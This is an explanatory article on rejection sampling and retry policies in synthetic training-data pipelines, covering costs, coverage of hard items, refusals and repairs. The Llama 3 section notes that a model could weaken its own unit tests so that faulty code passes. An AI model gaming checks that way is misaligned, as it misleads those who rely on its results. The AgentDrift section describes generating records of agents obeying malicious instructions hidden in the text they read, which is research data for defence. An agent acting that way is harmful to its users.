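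For a very long list, the average number of attempts per solved problem is

G(τ) / F(τ), where F(τ) = pass@τ and G(τ) = (1 − pass@0) + (1 − pass@1) + … + (1 − pass@(τ − 1))

G(τ) is the expected number of attempts on one visit to a problem, and F(τ) is the chance that the visit succeeds. The ratio G(τ)/F(τ) is therefore the attempts per accepted item in the table above, with τ in place of K.

Meir and colleagues prove that this ratio never falls as τ rises, whatever the spread of difficulty, so moving on after every failed attempt is optimal. This is because the average p among unsolved problems drops with each failure. Without other information about difficulty, the best choice is therefore always the problem with the fewest failures. If all problems had the same p, the order would not matter. The proof assumes independent attempts but allows for validator errors if the rates of false acceptance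 and false rejection add up to less than 1.

To measure the savings, the researchers recorded many attempts at each problem and replayed them in random order under both policies. The table gives the share of problems that Llama-3.1-8B solved at several budgets. GSM8K has grade-school math problems, HumanEval has programming problems, and MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions from many academic fields.

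| Benchmark | Budget in attempts per problem | Solve each to completion | Reset-and-Discard |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 1 | 9.3% | 63.7% |
| HumanEval | 5 | 39.8% | 88.4% |
| GSM8K | 1 | 33.6% | 81.3% |
| GSM8K | 3 | 98.3% | 99.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 1 | 10.4% | 46.5% |
| MMLU-Pro | 5 | 50.3% | 87.0% |

The savings were largest on SWE-bench Lite, where each attempt is a complete agent run averaging about ten steps. Solving 10 percent of 266 issues took 182 runs with Reset-and-Discard and 6,448 without it. Across the tested coverage targets of 5 to 25 percent, the method needed 17 to 36 times fewer runs and cost 18 to 38 times less.

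These comparisons overstate what a typical pipeline would save, because the baseline has no retry limit except the number of recorded attempts. On GSM8K, about 1 percent of the problems never passed. At 100 attempts each, the number recorded on HumanEval, these roughly 13 problems would take about as many attempts as trying every problem in the set once. A modest limit avoids most of these attempts. In the three-type example, retrying every item until it passes takes 18.1 attempts per accepted item, a limit of three takes 3.6, and moving on after each failure takes 2.5.

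Meir and colleagues compare different values of τ on HumanEval, and τ = 1 comes out best at every budget. But they report that τ = 4 covers only 19.8 percent of problems at a budget of one attempt per problem, which is too low for the procedure they describe. Since 63.9 percent of problems pass on the first try, a visit of up to four attempts should average at most 2.1, and that budget should cover at least 31 percent. The calculation appears to count four attempts for every visit, even when an earlier one passes. This doesn't affect the proof, but it makes the measured gap between small values of τ unreliable.

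The order of attempts also makes no difference if the pipeline has enough budget to finish. After n complete rounds with τ = 1, every item has had up to n attempts, as in an ordinary loop with K = n, and the total cost and the mix of accepted items are the same on average. But working in rounds lets the operator stop early without leaving part of the list untried.

### Distinct items and an even mix

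Coverage@cost counts an easy item and a hard one equally, so a policy that maximizes it collects the easy items first. Suppose the three-type list contains 1,000 items of each type and the budget is 3,000 attempts. The calculated results are:

| Policy | Easy | Medium | Hard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt at every item | 900 | 300 | 20 | 1,220 |
| Item by item, K = 10 | 222 | 216 | 41 | 479 |
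| Item by item, K = 100 | 63 | 63 | 54 | 180 |

The first policy, Reset-and-Discard, spends the whole budget on its first round. It collects nearly seven times as many items as the loop with K = 100, but fewer than half as many hard ones. The loop with K = 100 reaches about 188 of the 3,000 items before the budget runs out, but the items it accepts are almost evenly mixed in difficulty.

If items are plentiful, an even mix with 1,000 accepted items of each type takes about 54,400 attempts, of which 50,000 go to the hard type. Each accepted hard item takes 1/p attempts on average, whatever the order of attempts, so only a higher p can reduce the total. Meir and colleagues therefore recommend running a small model in rounds first and sending only the unsolved problems to a larger, more expensive one.

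More passes with the same model can add only so much data. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) gave a rejection-sampling baseline four passes over a set of software tasks, which took about 272 GPU-hours, and kept the shortest successful run for each task. Tasks that the model failed on all four passes added no data.

### When yield falls because the data set grows

In some pipelines, samples already accepted lower the pass probability of new ones. NVIDIA's guide *Synthetic Data Generation for Financial AI Research with NVIDIA NeMo* describes one such pipeline for making half a million distinct financial news headlines. The model wrote headlines in batches for 12 topics and an "Other" category. Simple rules removed malformed text, which made up less than 1 percent of each batch. A deduplication step then converted each headline to an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning,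 and removed any headline with a cosine similarity above 0.90 to another in the batch or in the accumulated data.

The first batch of 50,000 headlines yielded 17,348 distinct ones, or 35 percent. The yield fell to 16 percent by batch 42, when the data set held 268,724 headlines, and to 15 percent in the last batch. NVIDIA attributes the early rejections mostly to repetition within a batch and the later ones mostly to collisions with earlier output. The model wrote 2.9 candidates for each new headline in the first batch and 6.8 in the last. In total, it wrote about 2.87 million headlines for the 502,536 that the pipeline kept. This estimate assumes 82 batches of 35,000, so it is slightly low, because the first few batches contained 50,000.

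When p varies between items, yield falls because hard items remain, and more attempts will slowly collect them. But if duplicates cause the decline, repeating the same prompt mostly produces more duplicates. NVIDIA therefore changed the prompt after each batch, using as examples the accepted headlines that were least typical of their neighbors and unlike any earlier examples. Yield barely moved between batches 42 and 82, although the data set nearly doubled. NVIDIA plausibly credits the changing examples, but it reports no run with fixed examples for comparison.

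The pipeline also adjusted how often it requested each category. After each batch, it multiplied each category's target share by the ratio of target to current share, limited to between 0.2 and 5. Rare categories such as credit ratings ended close to their 1 percent targets. "Other" remained overrepresented, even after NVIDIA removed the final surplus of 2,536 headlines from it.

The adjustment rule may explain part of this. A category's share of new accepted headlines is proportional to its weight times its survival rate in deduplication. If we ignore the restriction on the ratio, each category's share settles in proportion to its target times the square root of its survival rate. If headlines in "Other" survive four times as often as those in another category, "Other" will still end up with twice as much data relative to its target. Dividing each target by the measured survival rate would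 remove that imbalance if survival rates stayed stable.

### What attempt counts leave out

Attempts differ in length, and failed ones are often longer. Each accepted item requires exactly one successful attempt, so if A is the number of attempts per accepted item, the cost per accepted item is

c_success + (A − 1)·c_failure

where the two c terms are the average costs of a successful and a failed attempt. In the three-type example at K = 10, A is 6.3. If a failure costs twice as much as a success, an accepted item costs as much as 11.5 successful attempts, nearly double what the attempt count suggests.

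A reasoning model's failed attempts can realistically be twice as long as its successful ones. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) reports that incorrect responses to MATH problems averaged more than 6,000 tokens, compared with fewer than 3,000 for correct ones. For coding agents, *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) finds that failed runs were 12.6 to 82.5 percent longer than successful ones, depending on the agent and benchmark.

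Difficulty could explain some of this, since hard problems lead to both longer attempts and more failures. Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) tested this in *Beyond Resolution Rates* with 9,374 runs by 19 coding agents on the same 500 tasks. Every agent's failed runs were 14 to 112 percent longer than its successful ones. But when the researchers compared different agents on the same task, successful runs were longer, averaging 44.0 steps against 39.6 for failed runs. That comparison controls for difficulty but mixes strong agents with weak ones.

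*ShorterBetter* (2025) compared correct and incorrect responses from the same model to the same problem, which are what a retry loop produces. It drew ten responses to each of 150 mathematics problems from two small reasoning models and kept the problems with both correct and incorrect responses. On the same problem, incorrect responses were longer by an average of 5,541 tokens for one model and 5,910 for the other. At least for reasoning models, failed attempts use more tokens than successful ones, even at equal difficulty.

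A cap on each attempt limits this expense. *SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025), a pipeline for software-engineering data, stops each agent run after 75 steps or $2.00. Like any limit on length, this cap makes long correct solutions less likely to enter the data.

Validation can cost more than generation. Fatehi, Hassanzadeh and colleagues turn coded patient records into clinical notes in *A Multi-Agent Pipeline for Source-Grounded Synthetic Note Generation from Longitudinal Structured EHR* (2026). Several model evaluators check each note for errors and omissions, and the generator has up to three rounds to pass. Processing 1,485 patient encounters cost $29.64 for generation and $112.70 for evaluation. In one stage of *CoT Referring* (2025), which makes training data for locating objects in images, verification accounted for $39.30 of the $40.70 total. The verifier, GPT-4o, cost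 about 36 times as much per token as the generating model.

### Which check to run first

Since a rejected candidate needs no further checks, the order of the checks affects the cost. Suppose check 1 costs c₁ and passes a share a₁ of candidates, and check 2 costs c₂ and passes a share a₂, independently of check 1. Running check 1 first costs c₁ + a₁·c₂ per candidate, and the reverse order costs c₂ + a₂·c₁. Check 1 should go first if

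c₁ / (1 − a₁) < c₂ / (1 − a₂)

The check with the lowest cost per rejected candidate should run first. This is the cheapest check only if it rejects enough candidates. A check that costs 1 cent and rejects 1 percent of candidates costs $1 per rejection. One that costs 10 cents and rejects half costs 20 cents per rejection, so it should run first. Sometimes the order is fixed, as when code must parse before it can run.

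Early rejection saves the most when most candidates are bad. *FinInteract* (2026) makes ambiguous questions from passages in company filings. A first model tries to construct a question from each passage and rejects all but 11.5 percent of passages as unsuitable. A verifier then accepts 98.5 percent of the resulting questions. An unsuitable passage costs $0.020 because the pipeline stops there, while a suitable one costs $0.155 for the full process. Each accepted question therefore costs $0.31, compared with about $1.37 if every passage went through the full process. That ratio is approximate because the unit costs come from small samples of 20 and 6 runs.

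The same principle applies to checking tasks before an agent attempts them. In one run of *Simulate to Generalize* (2026), which trains agents to call software interfaces, a judge kept 10,509 of 32,009 generated tasks. Only those went to the teacher agent, which completed 8,020, and a judge accepted 6,265 of the resulting runs. The first check avoided 21,500 agent runs, most of them on tasks that were unsolvable, badly formatted or of the wrong type.

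### The price of one accepted example

Recent papers report costs per accepted example that differ by a factor of several thousand. At the high end, *daVinci-Env* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports spending $891,000 to build software environments and $576,000 to sample and select agent runs, about 13,000 of which were kept. *SAP* (2026) measured the cost of producing 500 validated conversations, in which an agent calls tools over several turns, with a pipeline that retries only the failed call.

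| Source | Accepted example | Cost per example |
|---|---|---|
| *PADMÉ* | Pair of agent runs | $0.024 |
| Fatehi and colleagues | Clinical note | about $0.10 |
| *FinInteract* | Ambiguous financial question | $0.31 |
| *SAP* | Multi-turn tool-use run | $0.49 |
| Fu and colleagues | Software-engineering run | about $44, or $113 with environments |

The costs reported in *FinInteract* exclude human spot-checks of 10 to 20 percent of accepted questions, and those reported by Fatehi and colleagues exclude engineering, storage and human review.

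The selection rule explains part of the high price in the last row. Fu and colleagues ran a model four times on each task and kept the correct runs only from tasks the model solved once or twice. In the three-type example, this rule would keep 68 percent of medium items, 8 percent of hard ones and 5 percent of easy ones. This means paying for many successful runs that are then discarded because the task was too easy.

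Solving tasks cost Yang and colleagues far more than creating them. They created tasks by inserting bugs into working code and kept each bug that broke at least one existing test. Dividing the cost per candidate by the share kept gives 0.7 cents per accepted bug when a model modifies a function, 11 cents when it rewrites one from its description, and 16 cents when it reverses an earlier code change. They then made 17,906 attempts to solve 8,686 tasks. 36 percent of the attempts succeeded, and they kept 5,016 runs after limiting repeats of the same task. That is 3.6 attempts per training example, or up to about $7 at the cap of $2.00 per attempt.

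The cheapest accepted example may not be the best value. When Yang and colleagues trained small models on solutions to each type of bug, those trained on solutions to the 0.7-cent type did worst, solving 5.7 percent of the test issues, compared with 9.2 percent for the 16-cent type. For bugs made by simple code edits, which had no model fees, the figure was 8.6 percent.

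## Which items are lost, and what extra attempts recover

Hard items are the best-documented losses, but pipelines also lose items when the model picks a tool that the validator forbids, runs out of tokens or refuses to answer. Extra attempts recover hard items, but each additional item takes more attempts to recover. They recover much less when every attempt at an item fails for the same reason.

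### Hard problems missing from MetaMathQA

MetaMathQA is a set of 395,000 mathematics examples that its developers generated with GPT-3.5. Some are new solutions to the training problems in MATH, a collection of competition problems that people graded from Level 1 (easiest) to Level 5. The developers sampled several solutions per problem and kept those with the right final answer. Tong and colleagues found that 51.1 percent of Level 5 problems had no solution left after this step. Level 5 has the most problems, but it accounted for only 10.5 percent of the new solutions.

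Tong and colleagues found a similar gap with DeepSeekMath-7B-RL, a model trained for mathematics. They drew the same number of candidates for every problem, and 37 percent of the Level 5 problems had no correct solution. The table shows the share of MATH training problems with at least one accepted solution in both sets and in DART-Math, which draws more candidates for hard problems.

| Data set | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
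|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMathQA | 98.1% | 93.6% | 86.7% | 76.6% | 48.9% |
| Equal draws | 99.6% | 98.2% | 95.2% | 89.8% | 62.9% |
| DART-Math | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.1% |

Tong and colleagues rightly warn that a high total can hide a gap like this, but the total coverage they report for MetaMathQA, 82.8 percent, looks too high. They put it only 2.1 points below the equal-draws set's total, which can't be right, because MetaMathQA trails that set at every level, and by 14 points at the largest one.

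### How DART-Math fills the gap

The model could solve most of the problems that were missing solutions. On 500 MATH test problems, DeepSeekMath-7B-RL solved 90 percent at least once with a little over 100 draws per problem, and more than 99 percent with enough draws.

DART-Math uses two allocation rules. Uniform sets a target of 40 correct solutions for every problem, while Prop2Diff sets a target proportional to the problem's failure rate, up to 192. If almost every attempt at the hardest problems fails, the target is about 96 for a problem where half the attempts fail and about 19 for one where a tenth fail. Prop2Diff also guarantees every problem at least one solution, because a small overall target could otherwise leave the easiest problems with none.

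Under Uniform, the average number of solutions per problem drops only from 40.0 at Level 1 to 37.1 at Level 5. Under Prop2Diff, it rises from 14.3 to 107.1 over the same levels, and the grade-school problems in GSM8K average 8.5 solutions each.

The cap on draws per problem determines which problems fall short of their targets. A problem will usually collect T solutions within N draws if its pass probability is above T/N. Uniform's target is 40 solutions per problem, so a cap of 2,048 draws puts this threshold at about 0.02. More than 90 percent of problems reached the target at that cap, for a total of about 5 million draws. Prop2Diff needed a cap of at least 8,000 and more than 15 million draws to get 90 percent of problems to their targets. Its target for the hardest problems is 192 solutions, which gives nearly the same threshold, 0.024. Prop2Diff requires more draws because it collects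 almost five times as many solutions to each of those problems.

Tong and colleagues went further and drew about 150 million candidates, which brought more than 95 percent of problems to their targets. This took about 160 days of A100 GPU time. At the same rate, 15 million draws would take about 16 days, so covering the last few percent of problems raised GPU time about tenfold. Each finished set has roughly 590,000 examples, or one for every 250 candidates. The researchers suggest that stopping at 85 or 90 percent might barely affect the trained model, but they did not test this.

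### What the extra solutions did for trained models

To measure the effect on training, Tong and colleagues fine-tuned four base models on sets of about 590,000 examples from the same generator. The sets differed in how they divided the examples among problems. These are the average accuracies on six mathematics benchmarks:

| Base model | Equal draws | Uniform | Prop2Diff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 34.3% | 37.4% | 38.8% |
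| Llama3-8B | 35.2% | 38.7% | 39.7% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 48.3% | 49.2% | 49.4% |
| Llama3-70B | 48.5% | 49.1% | 49.3% |

Llama3-8B gained most on harder tests. Its MATH score was 39.7 percent with equal draws, 45.3 with Uniform and 46.6 with Prop2Diff. On the easier GSM8K, Prop2Diff lowered the scores of all four base models by 0.6 to 1.4 points. The paper also highlights a rise from 21.2 to 46.6 percent on MATH for Llama3-8B, but that comparison starts from the model before any fine-tuning, and fine-tuning on data from equal draws accounts for 18.5 of the 25.4 points.

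The two stronger base models gained only about a point on average. Tong and colleagues suggest that these models had already learned most of what they could from the MATH and GSM8K problems, so new problems would help them more than new solutions. DeepSeekMath-7B passed 50 percent on MATH after training on a few thousand examples, and increasing that to a million added only about 3 points. Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B gained more than 20 points over the same range.

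Coverage alone does not explain the gains. When the researchers added one correct solution for each hard problem that equal draws had missed, the MATH score barely changed, but guaranteeing a solution for each easy problem in small Prop2Diff sets raised GSM8K accuracy by about 8 points. They conclude that a model needs many examples to learn from complex problems. The final DART-Math sets also include the original human solutions. If the sets in this experiment did too, each hard problem already had an example, which may be another reason the MATH score barely changed. The result would then reveal little about problems that are missing altogether.

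### Retrying only the unsolved problems

Uniform keeps drawing after the first success. A simpler approach makes extra draws only for problems with no correct solution yet. Tong and colleagues rebuilt two earlier methods of this type, ToRA and MARIO, which also limit how many correct solutions they keep per problem. The rebuilt ToRA covered 93.4 percent of the MATH training problems and the rebuilt MARIO covered 91.3 percent, compared with 84.9 percent when every problem got the same number of draws.

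Tong and colleagues object that these sets still favor easy problems, but the bias is small. The rebuilt ToRA set has 5.0 solutions per Level 1 problem and 3.8 per Level 5 problem. The limit on solutions per problem probably explains much of why the difference is so small.

*Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a version with three rounds of 2, 10 and 100 draws per problem. It keeps every correct solution and passes only unsolved problems to the next round. For the three-type list used earlier (p = 0.9, 0.3 and 0.02), this schedule would yield 1.9 solutions per easy item, 2.5 per medium item and 1.8 per hard item, at an average of 33 draws per item. Giving every item 100 draws would take three times as many draws and yield 90, 30 and 2 solutions. The staged schedule collects nearly as many hard solutions, with far fewer easy ones.

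### Losses that follow a category

In *AgentDrift* (2026), Pinjari and Saint-Germain describe a pipeline in which a category kept failing for a reason unrelated to difficulty. The pipeline generates records of AI agents at work, including some in which the agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the text it reads. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct wrote the records for 30 cells, each combining one of five domains, such as banking or email, with one of six record types. Generation for a cell stopped when the cell filled its quota or its rejections reached three times the quota.

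The pipeline accepted 12,536 of 15,900 candidates, or 79 percent. Twenty-nine cells filled their quotas, and 91 percent of their attempts were accepted. The remaining cell covered banking records in which the agent serves the attacker from the moment it reads the malicious text. It reached its limit of 2,160 rejections with only 256 of its 720 records accepted. The other banking cells had a yield of 88 percent, so the banking domain alone does not explain the shortfall.

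The validator allows only tools on a fixed list for each domain, and most of the cell's rejections occurred because the banking list has no tool for sending messages. The model usually wrote successful attacks that emailed data to the attacker, and in the rejection log, 1,956 of the cell's 2,160 rejections involved a call to a forwarding or sending tool. Across the corpus, 84 percent of rejections were for tools outside the list, and nearly all the rest were for malformed output.

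Meeting the quota at the cell's yield of 10.6 percent would have taken about 6,800 candidates. A higher limit would have filled the quota, but the accepted records would still have contained only attacks that use banking tools. Pinjari and Saint-Germain decided against adding the missing tools because the attacks would then have succeeded through tools that the domain does not have. The paper reports this deliberate restriction, which caused the shortfall, so users of the data can take it into account.

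Other categories disappear completely. In *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) built 3,000 tasks from 500 existing programs in 46 software families, many of them scientific. The agent sees examples of a program's inputs and outputs and must write a new program that gives the same results on hidden inputs. Qwen3.8-Max solved 685 tasks in the first round and 838, or 28 percent, at least once in three rounds. It solved no tasks in 20 of the 46 families.

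A typical family has about 65 tasks, so each of these 20 represents nearly 200 failed attempts. At the overall success rate of 16 percent per attempt, even one family with no successes would be practically impossible, so the losses must depend on the software and not just on chance.

The later rounds may understate what retries can recover. The two later rounds produced 737 successes, about 370 each, compared with 685 in the first round. The model and the validator were the same, so the drop may come from missing runs, which the researchers count as failures. Still, retries are unlikely to fix many of the failures. In the first round, 1,591 of the 2,781 attempts that left a runnable program produced one that gave the same output for different hidden inputs.

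Other models did not fill the gaps either. Li and colleagues tested eight models on 100 tasks, allowing up to 500 turns and three hours per task, up from 100 turns and one hour in the first round. Of the 44 successful runs, none was on the 27 tasks from earth and space sciences or from data and document processing, and only one was on the 15 tasks from life and molecular sciences.

The finished training set has 3,000 entries, the same number as the task list, because the researchers repeated successful runs. They mostly repeated runs from tasks with a single success, which gives more weight to the harder of the tasks the model solved. Repeating runs cannot restore the 20 missing families, and a reader can't tell from the number of entries that they are missing.

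### When easy items have more rejections

Rejection does not always increase with difficulty. Rana and Ivanov (2026), in *Anchor*, generate tasks in which an agent must plan purchases and production for a company. A program, not a language model, samples the quantities, prices and deadlines for each task. A solver then looks for a valid plan, and if it finds none, the program discards the sample and draws another. Their pipeline discarded 732 samples to produce 300 tasks:

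| Difficulty | Accepted tasks | Discards | Discards per accepted task | Tasks that needed a redraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50 | 253 | 5.1 | 40% |
| Medium | 166 | 243 | 1.5 | 48% |
| Hard | 84 | 236 | 2.8 | 67% |

The easy tasks had the most discards per accepted task, even though coding agents solved 70.5 percent of them within five tries, compared with 22.3 percent of the hard ones. A task can be hard to generate and easy to solve, or the reverse, so the rejection rate is a poor measure of difficulty when the validator checks the task itself.

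The last column shows the opposite pattern, with hard tasks most likely to need a redraw. Thirty of the 50 easy tasks passed at once, and the other 20 accounted for all 253 discards, an average of nearly 13 each. Some easy settings must therefore rarely allow a valid plan, possibly because easy tasks have no factory production to cover a shortage, so stock and suppliers must meet all demand. An average over all 50 easy tasks hides the difference between those that passed at once and those that needed redraws.

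The loss also depends on why a sample was discarded. Rana and Ivanov attribute 275 discards to quick checks before solving and the other 457 to solver timeouts, but their appendix lists 408 solver results as infeasible and only 59 as undecided. Discarding an infeasible sample loses nothing because no valid task exists. A timeout may discard a valid task that takes longer to solve, and such tasks are probably among the more complex ones.

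### Items removed on purpose

Some pipelines deliberately remove both the easiest and the hardest items. *SlimSearcher* (2026), which trains agents to search the web, runs each query four times and keeps only those the agent solves one to three times, in order to exclude trivial and impossible queries.

Four runs are too few to identify an impossible query. In the three-type example, this rule would mainly select medium items, keeping 75 percent of them, compared with 34 percent of easy items and 8 percent of hard ones. The other 92 percent of hard items would fail all four runs and look impossible, although the model would eventually solve each of them.

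*SwS* (2025), which generates mathematics problems for reinforcement learning, keeps only those that the model being trained solves 25 to 75 percent of the time, about 35 percent of the problems generated. The largest groups among the discarded problems were those the model always solved and those it never solved. The smallest model tested, with 3 billion parameters, had the highest share of problems it never solved. A problem discarded as too hard for one model may therefore be kept for another.

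*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that the final stage of its problem filtering discards about 97 percent of 29 million problems. Most of the problems have no reference answer, so the developers filter solutions by agreement between independent samples. They point out that this filter also removes many incomplete or ambiguous problems. But agreement tends to fall as problems get harder, so it may also remove clear problems that the model seldom solves.

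### Limits on accepted candidates

A pipeline may keep only some of the accepted candidates for each item. Yu and colleagues, for example, keep at most two runs per weather question. Their 4-billion-parameter model earned full credit with the required tool on 1,801 runs (31.7 percent), and their 27-billion-parameter model did so on 3,125 (55.0 percent). These figures are consistent with eight runs for each of 710 questions.

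The limit stops easy questions from dominating the data but adds no solutions for questions that never pass. With eight draws in the three-type example, keeping every success would give an average of 7.2 solutions per easy question, 2.4 per medium question and 0.16 per hard question. A limit of two changes these averages to 2.0, 1.7 and 0.16. Easy and medium questions are then nearly even, but hard ones still make up only 4 percent of the data.

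Yu and colleagues break ties in favor of fewer errors, then fewer turns, then shorter responses. This shortens the examples for easy questions most, because those questions have the most passing runs to choose from. Suppose a model's correct answers are spread evenly between 1,000 and 3,000 tokens, whatever the question. If seven runs pass, the two shortest average about 1,375 tokens, but if only one passes, its expected length is 2,000 tokens. Harder questions would appear to need longer answers in the finished data, even though the model's answers were equally long for both.

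The preference for few errors also removes useful behavior. A run in which the model makes a coding mistake and repairs it can still qualify, but it ranks below any run without mistakes. The data will therefore contain repairs mainly for questions with few successes. *SlimSearcher* is stricter and keeps only the correct run with the best combined score for tool costs and token count. This suits teaching an agent to search efficiently, but it leaves few training examples of long searches that eventually succeed.

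### Output that runs out of tokens

A token limit can make an item look much harder than it is. Suppose a model would solve a problem in 30 percent of attempts, but 90 percent of its correct solutions exceed the limit. The pass probability drops from 0.3 to 0.03, and survival at K = 10 drops from 97 percent to 26 percent. Extra draws can recover only the correct solutions that fit. Tong and colleagues stopped every solution at 2,048 tokens, so some of the problems that failed thousands of times may have needed a higher limit rather than more draws.

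Some developers also remove long solutions that did finish. *Mitigating Visual Forgetting via Take-along Visual Conditioning for Multi-modal Long CoT Reasoning* (2025) describes an image-reasoning data set in which many accepted answers were close to the token limit. Manual checks showed that these long answers often contained logical errors, miscalculations or shortcuts that would not work in general. The developers therefore kept only answers of 200 to 8,000 tokens.

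For difficult mathematics, *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* reports the opposite. Restricting the training data to solutions under 8,000 tokens substantially reduced performance, while removing short solutions did no harm or helped slightly. These training experiments test the effect directly, whereas the evidence for removing long answers comes from reading samples. Long answers may also be better from some generators than from others. A developer considering a length limit should therefore train on the data with and without it before discarding anything.

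A length filter can remove a large part of a data set. *OpenThoughts* (2025) tests limits of 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens on reasoning traces that average 11,600 tokens. If no trace is longer than about 16,000 tokens, the length used in training, an average that high means that even the 8,192-token limit removes at least two fifths of the traces.

Keeping the unfinished text is a poor alternative. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) compares web agents trained on the same runs with different amounts of the teacher's reasoning. On WebArena, a test of web browsing, the agent trained on full reasoning succeeded on 41.5 percent of tasks, and the agent trained on no reasoning succeeded on 33.6 percent. Cutting each block of reasoning to 500 characters gave 31.0 percent, and cutting it to 250 gave 26.8 percent. Reasoning that breaks off was worse than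 none, probably because the agent learned to stop in the middle of a thought.

Output can be unfinished because it reached the token limit or because the model stopped early. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) examined answers from fine-tuned versions of Olmo-3-7B, a small open model. After one type of fine-tuning, 41.8 percent of answers to chemistry questions had unfinished reasoning, and nearly all of these had used the full allowance of 32,768 tokens. After another type, 78.9 percent of answers to GSM8K problems had unfinished reasoning, and the model had ended all of these before the limit. A higher limit might let some of the chemistry answers finish but would not help the GSM8K ones. These were test answers rather than training data, but the same two faults can occur in any generator.

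### Refusals

Refusals remove more candidates from some topics than from others. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, before any changes to its tone, refused 633 of 14,000 medical prompts and 18 of 14,000 trivia prompts. The study removed these refusals before scoring accuracy. If the same model generated training data at these rates, medical prompts would lose about 35 times as many candidates as trivia prompts, though still only 4.5 percent.

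The loss also depends on the model. GPT-4o refused 40 of the medical prompts, and a Llama model trained to sound warmer refused 50. A prompt that one model refuses on every attempt may therefore get an answer from another on the first.

The study detects refusals by searching for phrases such as "I can't" and "I'm sorry, but". This requires little computation but could also flag good answers, such as a medical answer that quotes a patient saying "I can't sleep". These false matches would add to the losses in the medical category, where real refusals are most common.

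Safety training has the reverse problem, because the pipeline needs refusals and loses prompts when the model complies. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), the model gets one attempt to refuse each harmful prompt, with instructions that steer it toward refusing, and a second model checks the response. The paper calls the prompts without an accepted refusal the "drop set". These are probably among the prompts where the model most needs training, since it failed to refuse even with those instructions.

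The paper tests several ways to recover the drop set. One retries each prompt several times, and another attaches a ready-made neutral refusal to it. Attaching a ready-made refusal takes little compute and works for every recorded prompt, but the model did not write the refusal for that prompt. A combined method retries first, then uses ready-made refusals for the prompts that remain, repeating each refusal at most five times. This restores the full list of prompts, though some responses are generic.

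### What a pipeline needs to log

Estimating pass probabilities already requires a record of every attempt, including attempts at discarded items. To reveal these losses as well, each record should include the item, its category, the attempt number, the output length and the reason for any rejection. Useful categories include properties that the validator ignores, such as topic, difficulty level or software family. Tong and colleagues needed difficulty levels to find the gap at Level 5, and Li and colleagues needed software families to count the empty ones.

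The failure reasons show whether more attempts are likely to help. Wrong answers that differ from one attempt to the next suggest a hard item that may eventually pass. Output that stops at the token limit needs a higher limit, and repeated refusals are a reason to try another model. Repeated calls to the same forbidden tool suggest a conflict between the prompt and the validator. Runs that did not finish because of technical problems need a separate label, because counting them as failures makes an item look harder than it is.

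Yield per category shows where the losses are. If a category gets n independent attempts with an average pass probability of p̄, the chance that all of them fail is at most e^(−n·p̄), which is below 5 percent once p̄ exceeds 3/n. A typical family of scientific tasks with no accepted items had 195 attempts, so its p̄ is probably below 1.5 percent. After 10 failed attempts, p̄ could still be as high as 26 percent, so a small category with no accepted items may just need more attempts.

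Checking these yields during a run can prevent most of the wasted attempts. In AgentDrift, the failing banking cell would have produced about 11 acceptances from its first 100 candidates at its final yield, compared with about 91 in a typical cell. Pausing then would have revealed the missing email tools before the model wrote another 2,300 candidates.

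## Repairing, hinting and constraining instead of drawing again

Independent retries recover hard items slowly, and they never recover an item if every attempt fails for the same reason. Many pipelines therefore show the model its mistake, reveal part of the answer, continue from a promising partial solution, or block invalid text during generation. These methods usually make an item more likely to pass the filter, but they also change the text that ends up in the data.

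### What a repair does to the accepted text

With independent retries, the accepted candidates follow g, the model's own distribution conditioned on passing. A repair draws from a different distribution, because the prompt now contains the failed candidate and the error message. Let r(y|z) be the probability that the model writes y after seeing its failed candidate z. With one ordinary attempt and one repair, the probability that the loop delivers a passing candidate y is

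a(y) + Σ a(z)·r(y|z), summed over all failing candidates z

The first term is proportional to g. The second depends on which mistakes the model makes and how it edits them, so the total is generally no longer proportional to g.

The model solves the hard item from earlier by algebra with probability 0.018 and by geometry with probability 0.002. Suppose that half of its failed attempts use each method, and that a repair keeps the method and succeeds 30 percent of the time. With one repair after each failure, the item survives 31 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for two independent attempts. But the accepted solutions are 53 percent algebraic and 47 percent geometric, because most of them are repaired failures, which are split evenly between the two methods. Independent retries would keep the ratio at nine to one.

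In this example, 94 percent of the accepted solutions to the hard item are repairs, compared with only 3 percent for an easy item with p = 0.9 and the same repair rate. Repaired text is therefore concentrated in the hard items, and a model trained on the data may learn to associate difficult problems with the style of a patched answer. A repair may also mention "the corrected version" or guard against an error that a reader of the finished example never sees. Weighting items by their survival probability can restore the mix of items, but it doesn't change the share of repairs within each item.

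### Llama 3's code pipeline

Meta used repairs on a large scale to make coding data for Llama 3. Meta's Llama Team (2024) reports in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* that training the largest model, which has 405 billion parameters, on its own output did not help and could make it worse. The team therefore ran the code to add information from outside the model.

The pipeline produced about a million coding dialogues. Llama 3 wrote a solution to each programming problem, and a parser and a linter checked it. The model then wrote unit tests, which the pipeline ran with the solution. If any step failed, the model received the problem, the faulty solution and the output of the tool that rejected it, and tried to revise its work. The data set includes only dialogues that eventually passed every check. About 20 percent of the solutions were wrong at first, and the model then corrected them.

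After a failed test, the model could change either the code or the test. Changing the test is appropriate when the test is incorrect, but it also lets faulty programs pass. So the 20 percent may include some programs that passed only because the model weakened its own tests.

The Llama 3 team often could not run the code in answers that mixed prose with code, so it used earlier versions of the model to score each answer zero or one for correctness and zero or one for style. It kept only answers that scored one on both. Benchmark scores fell, which the team attributes mainly to the filter removing a disproportionate number of examples with challenging prompts.

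Without relaxing the filter, the team revised the answers to some of the most challenging examples until the judge accepted them, which it says gave the best results. The report doesn't give the size of the drop in scores or the share of the recovery that came from the revised examples, so this is a developer's account and not a controlled experiment. It is consistent with the finding of Tong and colleagues that adding solutions to hard problems improves a model. The revisions restored hard prompts to the data, but the answers had been repeatedly edited to satisfy one particular judge.

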